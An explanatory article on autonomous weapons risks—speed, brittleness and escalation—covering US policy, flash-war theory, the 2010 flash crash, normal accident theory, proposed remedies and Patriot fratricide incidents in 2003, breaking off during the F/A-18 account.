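# Realistic risks of autonomous weapons: speed, brittleness and escalation

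## What autonomous weapons are and what the three risks mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People still build it, launch it and decide roughly where it goes, but nobody approves individual attacks. Such weapons predate the current AI boom. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar transmitters on its own. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the Harpy arguably already met the Pentagon's definition.

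The three main worries about autonomous weapons are that they act faster than people can supervise, that they fail in conditions they weren't designed for, and that they may widen a conflict without anyone intending it.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its function, not its appearance. A large armed drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot on the ground picks every target, while a fairly simple device with a sensor and a fixed target profile can be one without any artificial intelligence. In practice, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

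States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Government experts have been meeting on the subject for about a decade, and in 2025 they were still arguing over the wording of a definition. Armies also describe the human role differently. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the United States asks for "appropriate levels" of human judgment, Britain for "meaningful human control", and NATO for judgment, care and clear human responsibility. The disagreement affects how people interpret real events. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that had engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this, and examining the outside of a Kargu-2 would not show who is right.

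With a human *on* the loop, a weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that the Pentagon counts such weapons as autonomous because they can attack without further input after activation. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected, and the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous.

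### Who chooses the target, and who can stop the attack

Public discussion tends to lump together five kinds of system. Two questions separate them.

| System | Who chooses the target | Who can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Automated air defence | Software, in automatic mode; the operator, in manual mode | The operator, if the seconds allow |
| Loitering munition | A pilot or the onboard software, depending on model and settings | The operator, while the radio link holds |
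| Terminal guidance | Usually a person | The person, until the final approach; afterwards often nobody |
| Swarm | A person may name a group or an area, and software assigns the drones | One operator for many drones, if anyone |
| Decision-support system | A person, from the software's recommendations | The person who approves, or anyone further down the chain of command |

Automated air defences are the oldest case of a human on the loop. Radar tracks an incoming object, software classifies it and ranks the threat, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless the operator intervenes. The target is usually a missile or an aircraft, so the recognition problem is narrower than finding a soldier in a village, but mistakes still happen. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Militaries call a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces fratricide.

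A loitering munition is a drone that searches an area and destroys itself on the target it attacks. The term applies whether a human or the drone chooses the target. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, which Russia fielded in February 2025, as autonomous from search to strike. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius is kept semi-autonomous by a software setting and a standing order, both of which an army could change quickly.

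Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has chosen. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after the data link failed, and the pilot gave up control only for the final dive. When a person chooses the target first, the weapon has far fewer ways to behave unexpectedly. It can still hit the wrong thing if the scene changes after lock-on.

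"Swarm" describes how drones coordinate but doesn't specify how much they decide for themselves. Just Security gives a test case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the swarm now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? Under the American rules, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", but those rules do not make clear how narrowly the operator must define the group.

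A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people but does not fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It is still relevant here because the person who approves its recommendations may add very little judgment of their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and an officer who has a long list of recommended targets and little time to review them is likely to show this bias.

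### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve weapons subject to its senior review before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

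Contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses. It also does not require a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but this is hard to reconcile with the directive's separate category for weapons that need no further operator input.

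On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) and Just Security. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary about the danger of shortening tests to field weapons sooner. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised edition appears to have come out. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo from January "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The word "apparently" is sensible, because a memo can change practice without changing the directive. In July Just Security still treated the requirement as current policy.

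### Speed, brittleness and escalation

Speed is a risk when an autonomous weapon can go from detection to attack in less time than a person needs to notice what it is doing, understand it and call it off. Speed is also the main reason to buy these weapons. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away gives a ship's crew about 80 seconds to respond, so some defensive tasks are possible only with automation. Military planners extend this reasoning well beyond missile defence. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

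A brittle system performs well in familiar conditions but fails sharply when conditions change. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. An image recogniser trained on summer photographs of tanks may perform badly on tanks under snow or netting, and its confidence score may stay high even when it is wrong. A thousand drones with the same recogniser can also repeat, within hours, a mistake that one confused gunner would make only once.

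Weapons can fail for reasons other than brittleness. The 2012 edition of the directive, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human error, breakdowns between operator and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure. An accident report therefore has to establish the cause before it counts as evidence of brittleness.

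Even a good recogniser produces many false alarms when real targets are scarce. The base rate of something is how common it is before any alarm or test result is considered. Suppose that 1 vehicle in 100 on a road is a missile launcher, and that a recogniser flags 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Among 10,000 vehicles it flags 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so about five alarms in six are false. The recogniser has the same error rates as it had on the test range, but perhaps half the vehicles there were launchers, so a much smaller share of its alarms were false.

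Someone has to monitor a system after it is fielded to catch such problems. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for automatic target identification. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

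Escalation is a widening or intensification of conflict, and it comes about in different ways.

- **Deliberate escalation** is a choice. In February 1917 Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in the knowledge that the United States would probably enter the war.
- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from an intended act that crosses a line the other side holds and the actor did not recognise. In the autumn of 1950 American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, misjudged what Beijing would tolerate, and found themselves at war with China.
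- **Accidental escalation** follows from an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction. In August 1940 German bombers that had lost their way hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks German bombers were attacking London on purpose.

An autonomous weapon could play a part in any of these kinds of escalation. A government might escalate on purpose because it can do so without risking crews. A patrol drone might follow its instructions and shoot at something the other side regards as off limits, or it might mistake a fishing boat for a threat. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that grows as machines react to each other before people can intervene.

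### How the risks join up

The most cited danger is a chain of all three. A weapon mistakes a harmless or neutral object for a target, nobody has time to correct it, and the other side responds to what looks like an attack. Written as probabilities, the risk for one engagement is:

P(wider conflict) = P(recognition error) × P(no correction, given the error) × P(escalating response, given the attack)

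In an example with invented numbers, a weapon errs once in 1,000 engagements, supervisors miss half of the errors, and 1 in 50 of the resulting wrongful attacks draws a response that widens the conflict. Each engagement then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of widening the conflict this way. If an army runs 10,000 engagements near a tense border, the chance of at least one such outcome is nearly 10%.

Each factor needs its own kind of evidence. Tests on images can measure the first but not the other two, so showing that drones misidentify trucks does not show that they start wars. Experiments with operators can provide evidence about the second. The third depends on what governments do after a mistake, and they often hold back. For example, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China protested furiously, but no fighting followed.

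The factors are also linked, because a crisis brings jamming, unfamiliar traffic and tired operators all at once and makes the other side quicker to assume the worst. An error rate measured on a calm test range will therefore understate the rate in a crisis. An adversary may also try to set off or exploit this chain. The Office of Senator Gallego published questions that included whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents in order to undermine American basing and overflight rights. The chain can also occur without a recognition error, since a weapon can identify its target correctly and still cross a red line its owner did not know about.

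### The political stakes

Governments are now writing rules for autonomous weapons, and the rules they need depend on where the weaknesses are. If recognition is the main problem, better testing and narrower missions may be enough. If supervision fails, requiring a human on the loop gives false reassurance. If the danger lies in how rivals respond, one country's internal policy cannot remove it, so rivals have to talk to each other. A ban based on exaggerated fears could take away defences that save crews, while complacency could lead armies to build their plans around weapons they cannot control. A US Senate defence bill would require human judgment in AI-assisted attack planning and would require reports to Congress on autonomous weapons incidents, though the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls its passage uncertain.

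The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form. They did not commit to making it binding. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) described the outcome as formal negotiations, but according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop". The convention works by consensus, so a few states can hold back the rest. More than 100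 states wanted new law. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia led the resistance and the United States was reluctant to commit itself. ABC Color also lists Israel among the opponents.

Treaty supporters argue that armies are already deploying these weapons and that their practices will become hard to change before the law addresses them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, warns of indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability when no person chose the victim. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It points to the 163 states that backed a call for negotiations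 in a UN General Assembly committee in October, as Anews reported.

Those who think existing law suffices point out that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. They argue that a weapon too unpredictable to be used within these rules is already unlawful to use, and that a treaty would mostly add disputes over definitions, along with limits that only scrupulous armies would obey. Armies also have selfish reasons to avoid weapons that misfire. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official assigned in 2022 to update Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, but would also like Congress to write the human role into law.

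The legal debate is mostly about brittleness and control, and largely leaves out escalation. Humanitarian law governs how the parties to a war fight and has little bearing on whether the war spreads. An autonomous boat could sink a warship without harming any civilians and still bring a third country into the fighting. The experts' new mandate covers the application of humanitarian law "alongside other possible measures", and any rule meant to slow down a crisis would have to be one of those other measures.

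## The theory of escalation at machine speed

The theory that automated forces could escalate into a war nobody chose draws on Cold War nuclear strategy, which examined what tempts a government to strike first in a crisis. It also draws on the study of industrial accidents, including the American sociologist Charles Perrow's work on why carefully run plants still have disasters. Writers on autonomous weapons have combined the two and added a modern example, the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, in which trading programs reacted to each other faster than their owners could follow.

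### Crisis stability

In 1985 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called a weapon destabilising if it gives a government more reason to attack in a crisis, especially before there has been time to gather information and think. The office had nuclear weapons in mind. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons.

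In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, two hostile powers are in a severe crisis and have swarms of armed drones close to each other. Drones that wait for orders may not survive long enough to fire, so their designers have a reason to let the software evade or counter-attack within a fraction of a second. The shooting then starts because of something ambiguous, such as a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other side's drones, or a component failure. Altmann and Sauer add that nobody could test such an encounter beforehand, which seems right, since neither side would share its software with the other.

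They also think these weapons make a deliberate surprise attack more tempting. The attacker risks no crews, the drones can be cheap, and a swarm that comes from many directions is hard to stop. They concede that none of this is new by itself and that people don't necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap. They worry that the combination rewards whoever moves first.

The worry is greatest between nuclear powers. Small drones could damage the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces depend on. An attacker might have little confidence in disarming an enemy this way, but the possibility would make the enemy more nervous. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, likewise expects swarms to pressure nuclear-armed states to use their weapons before they lose them. Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to conflicts in which both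 sides have autonomous weapons, so campaigns against poorly equipped insurgents cannot test it.

### The time budget

At 900 metres a second instead of 300, a missile first seen 25 kilometres away reaches a ship in about 28 seconds instead of 83. The crew does not get all of that time to decide. The radar and software need some of it to confirm the track, the interceptor needs some to fly out, and the interception has to happen at a safe distance from the ship. The time left for a person is:

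T = (D − d) / v − d / u − s

Here D is the distance at detection, d is the distance at which the interceptor meets the missile, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed, and s is the number of seconds the radar and software take.

Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile 5 kilometres out, the interceptor averages 600 metres a second, and the radar and software take 10 seconds. The slower missile leaves the crew about 48 seconds to decide, and the faster one leaves about 4. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by a factor of twelve because the interceptor, radar and software still take the same time.

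In four seconds a person can do little more than press the button the software recommends, so the case for automation is strong here. But it applies only to shooting down the missile. The ship that launched it will probably still be there in ten minutes, so the decision to fire back can usually wait. People who argue from machine speed often extend the case for automating the defensive shot to the retaliatory one without saying so. Some weapons also blur the difference, as Altmann and Sauer point out, because certain automatic systems already aim at the source of incoming fire.

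During the Cold War, people had more time to question a warning than a supervisor with four seconds has. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers took hours. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, from causes as mundane as sunlight on clouds or a training tape loaded by accident, and each time people checked and held back. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to consider the warning, doubted it and reported a malfunction.

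### The pressure to delegate

*When Speed Kills* (Horowitz 2019) treats speed and reduced human control as separate properties of autonomous weapons and examines how each affects deterrence and escalation. In practice the two tend to come together, because an army gets a weapon's full speed only by removing people from its decisions. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz noted that fighting at machine speed can lead a country to win or lose a conflict faster. A government that fears defeat within hours has a reason to act early and to let subordinates or software act without approval.

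Competition from rivals adds to the pressure to delegate decisions to machines. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, similarly told 80,000 Hours that armies speed up to keep pace with their rivals.

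How hard this pressure is to resist depends on what each side prefers. If both would rather keep people in charge as long as the other does, they face what game theorists call a stag hunt. The problem is then trust, and information about each other's forces can help. If each would choose the faster weapon whatever the other did, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and only an agreement they can enforce would hold them back. Work's remarks fit the stag hunt better, though a deputy secretary speaking in public would naturally describe his own side as reluctant.

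Delegation could also spread from conventional weapons to nuclear ones. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how fear of a rapid conventional defeat might lead a government to plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or to authorize commanders in advance to use them. He expects the danger to depend mostly on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The surer a government is of that ability, the less it gains from risky automation. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by it than the United States.

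The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a partial precedent. By most accounts, it was meant to detect a nuclear attack, check whether the General Staff was still responding and, if not, pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it ever became fully operational. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) observes that very few scholars today want to automate the use of nuclear weapons. However, two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence.

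### The feedback loop

Scharre warns that the result could be a flash war. A mistaken shot would lead to one only if the exchange grew, which depends on the size of each response relative to the one before. Starting from ten shots, the tenth response would be about 62 shots if each response were 1.2 times the last (10 × 1.2¹⁰), but only about one shot if each were 0.8 times the last (10 × 0.8¹⁰).

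This ratio depends partly on the rules that each side gives its weapons, such as two shots back for every one received, and partly on perception. Suppose both sides program their weapons to return one shot for each one received, but their sensors count 20% too many incoming shots because they misclassify decoys and debris as missiles. The ratio is then 1.2, and an exchange that both sides meant to keep level grows sixfold in ten steps. Brittle recognition can therefore cause escalation even when the rules are proportionate. Sensors that miss incoming shots have the opposite effect.

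The two sides can also have different ratios. If one side answers with 1.5 times the force it receives and the other with 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the force by 0.9 and the fighting dies down. A cautious side can therefore calm the exchange by itself, if it can survive the shots it leaves unanswered.

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs entered a harmless loop of this kind over an out-of-print biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out from the daily changes that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round multiplied the price by nearly 1.27, and within weeks the book was listed at $23.7 million. Altmann and Sauer, who cite the case, note that nobody bought a copy and that one of the sellers eventually intervened.

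Speed determines how long people have to change the ratio, but does not affect the ratio itself. Drones fighting a few hundred metres apart might get through ten exchanges in under a minute. Two ships 100 kilometres apart, firing missiles that fly at 300 metres a second, need nearly an hour for ten exchanges, however fast their software is, because each missile takes more than five minutes to arrive.

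Ammunition also limits growth. If an exchange starts with two missiles and each response is 1.2 times the size of the last salvo, the opening salvo and ten responses use up about 64 missiles. Five more responses bring the total to about 175, which is close to the number of launch cells on two American Arleigh Burke destroyers, many of which hold interceptors. The weapons' range keeps the fighting local unless somebody brings in more forces. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a unit may fire, can confine a weapon to one area or to self-defence. Attacks on ports or airfields in the enemy's homeland normally need political approval.

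A full flash war would have to get past all of these limits, but a flash skirmish between patrols could kill several hundred sailors without doing so. Leaders would then have to choose between war and restraint, with poor information and an angry public.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010, amid fears about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint investigation by the two American market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, began trading the contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program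 sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover. Some traded at a penny and others at $100,000, but by about 3 p.m. most were back near sensible prices. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the market losses at about $1 trillion, although the market recovered much of that the same afternoon. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

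The crash is good evidence that separately written programs, each reasonable by itself, can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about war, because the exchange had one operator and every trader in the contract had to accept its pause. Scharre, in Foreign Policy (2018), and Altmann and Sauer both point out that states have no authority above them that can impose a common set of rules. Military losses, such as a sunken ship, also can't be reversed the next day in the way that trades can be cancelled.

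Some differences make war look safer than the market. Trading programs all watched the same prices and could trade thousands of times in a few seconds at almost no cost, whereas missiles are expensive, run out, and take time to fly. But exchanges see their algorithms interact every working day and can learn from small failures. Altmann and Sauer report that minor crashes and interventions happen daily. Two hostile swarms might meet for the first time during a crisis, when a mistake matters most.

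The five-second pause in 2010 was automatic, although people tend to say that human judgment stopped the machines. People had written the rule that triggered it beforehand, when they had time to think.

### Normal accidents

Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains why some systems are prone to this kind of failure. Their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly causes the next and leaves no time to intervene. When a system has both properties, small faults sooner or later combine into a serious accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

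His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open in 1979. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' mistake was understandable.

Two opposing autonomous forces would probably have both properties to a high degree. Their software would form one interacting system that nobody had designed as a whole, and each side would hide its half and try to deceive the other. Automation would also remove much of the slack. Safety features might help less than hoped, since Perrow warned that they add new parts and therefore new interactions.

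Researchers who disagreed with Perrow studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that training, backups and a habit of reporting errors let organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found enough close calls to side largely with Perrow, although none of them had led to an accidental nuclear war. Horowitz's 2026 article leaves the dispute open. People who think luck prevented nuclear war during the Cold War have reason to worry about adding AI, while those who credit planning and training may find the risk manageable.

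Normal accident theory is also hard to refute, because it is consistent with both ten years without an accident and a disaster in the eleventh. It can help planners see that one arrangement is more dangerous than another, but it does not give an accident rate.

### Reasons for doubt

Horowitz points out in a 2026 article that many of the frightening scenarios assume governments will act against their own interests. Armies want weapons that work, and leaders do not like to limit their own options in a crisis. Automation might even slow a crisis down, because software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives a president more time to think.

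The web essay *Flash War* describes one such scenario in detail. Autonomous American aircraft lock their radars onto an apparent aggressor. Chinese defence software classifies the radar signals as the start of a massive attack, and within milliseconds coastal missile batteries switch to automatic fire. The last step is the least plausible, because somebody in Beijing would have to have decided beforehand to let software make that switch, and Chinese leaders would have strong reasons to refuse. Those reasons would be weaker for a small patrol drone than for a missile battery, though, and the first shots might well come from a drone.

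*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports one of the few experiments that bear on the theory. In 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups that differed only in what they knew about a fictional rival's AI capabilities. The groups' choices in the opening crisis did not differ significantly, and players in both mostly combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, instead of relying on force. But if the groups were about equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of at least 40 to 50 percentage points. The players also had time to talk, so the game tested how experts react to a rival with AI, not how machines react to each other.

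CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on past crises would give war a low probability because wars are rare. This may be true of software that estimates the chance of war, but a ship's defensive system classifies objects on radar, and it can misclassify them regardless of how likely war is.

Defensive automation may also remove the pressure to strike first. A garrison that trusts its defences to stop the opening salvo can wait to see whether an attack is real. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, notes that armies have so far used autonomous weapons mainly for tactical defence. He expects defenders to benefit from cheaper weapons and from ground they know and can alter. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke*, also finds that some uses of new military technology may strengthen defence, particularly alongside arms control that limits weapons' capabilities rather than their numbers.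 But the same defences can protect an invading army, and Kallenborn points to loitering munitions whose main purpose is to destroy air defences. He concludes that the overall effect is still unclear.

Governments may be less likely to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said that a person on board would have made a big difference, and he called off a retaliatory strike. But governments may also send drones where they would not send pilots, and shoot at drones when they would not shoot at crewed aircraft. If the number of incidents triples while the chance that each one escalates halves, the expected number of escalations rises by 50%. RAND's 2020 wargame and later experiments on lost drones provide some evidence on how people respond.

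Theory alone cannot settle the argument. Horowitz writes that the evidence needed for an empirical assessment is missing and that both sides have logical arguments. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys works through five scenarios in which autonomous weapons might change the course of a crisis. Scenarios like these can show how a crisis could escalate to war and where someone could prevent it, but they cannot show how likely that escalation is.

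The historical record provides little evidence about the odds of a flash war. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and no flash war has followed. But most of these weapons were defences against incoming missiles and aircraft, and they seldom if ever faced autonomous weapons that could shoot back.

### Proposed remedies

A limit on automatic return fire would target the feedback loop directly. Software could shoot down incoming missiles automatically, but a person would have to approve any shot at the ship or battery that launched them. This would stop the automatic part of the exchange from growing. But the launcher may fire again while the crew deliberates, and a commander who expects this will ask for an exemption. Drones also complicate the rule, because a loitering munition is both the incoming weapon and the platform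 that chose the target.

An army could also build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, such as a cap on the number of shots in ten minutes, after which a person must renew permission to fire. Stock markets introduced circuit breakers for individual shares after 2010, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants military leaders to learn from financial regulators. A military cap would not need a treaty, but an enemy who discovered the limit could use decoys to exhaust it and then attack. The army would therefore want to keep the limit secret, and a secret cap does little to reassure a rival.

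Altmann and Sauer discuss an agreement among the leading military powers to limit encounters between swarms and to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. They doubt that any capable state would accept such a loss of military power, and they favour a ban on autonomous weapons instead. Compliance with either would be hard to verify, because a drone's owner could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. They suggest that states install secure recorders that log sensor data and operators' commands, and hand over the records if someone suspects a violation. Such records could show afterwards whether a person approved an attack, but they would not stop an exchange.

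Confidence-building measures require less of governments. They include sharing information, admitting observers, agreeing on rules for military manoeuvres and limiting the readiness of forces. The best-known model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems. States would tell each other about deployments and accidents, so that a rival might believe a state that said its weapon had malfunctioned.

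He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and he expects a version for autonomous weapons to work best in peacetime. Outsiders cannot see how autonomous a weapon is, and information that makes a rival's weapons safer may also make them more effective. A government that had sunk a ship on purpose would also have an incentive to blame the software, so a government whose software really had failed might not be believed without evidence that the other side could check.

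Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over them, but the agreement does not cover conventional exchanges. Governments would still depend partly on direct communication to manage those, using channels such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline would be useless during a thirty-second drone fight, but it could matter a great deal in the following hour, when leaders were deciding how to interpret the fight.

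## Accidents with automated air defences

Automated air defences provide the longest record of weapons that classify and engage targets at speed. In 1983 the US Navy commissioned its first ship with Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The US Army fielded the Patriot missile system a year later. Crews have used both systems in war and shot down the wrong aircraft with both. Military investigators have published at least part of their findings.

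Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which a human supervises and can intervene. Aegis can also fire automatically, but a captain decided to fire in both cases when Aegis cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American jet in 2024. Those cases are evidence about how people use automated information, not about weapons that fire by themselves. The question of whether a person or an automated system decided to fire also arises for the American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026.

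### Patriot before 2003

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a wrong shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where objects are harder to tell apart.

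The Army's first guidance for Patriot crews was therefore not to use automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to work through each step of an engagement. Patriot seemed to do well, and Hawley thinks the Army became complacent. It cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that this information never reached operators' training or tactics.

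### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. An American Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried it electronically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen on board.

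The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributing factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

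The electronic query was part of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers a coded signal. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The aircraft might still have answered on a second, unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through another battery. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from the wider air picture, not that it fired by itself.

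Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and the ministry found that they had followed the rules.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The ministry says about one minute, and adds that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. Hawley says less than ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments. If the crew had a minute, better training might have saved the aircraft, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject what the screen showed.

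Engineers had written Patriot's criteria by hand, so investigators could look up which ones the Tornado had met. A system that learns to recognise targets from examples has no such list and may make different mistakes. The Patriot accidents are therefore good evidence of how crews treat a machine that seems certain, but they provide very little evidence of how often a learning system would be wrong.

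### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot commanders wanted an additional check before each shot. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone readied a launcher.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which the Army later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker searched the area and found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was killed.

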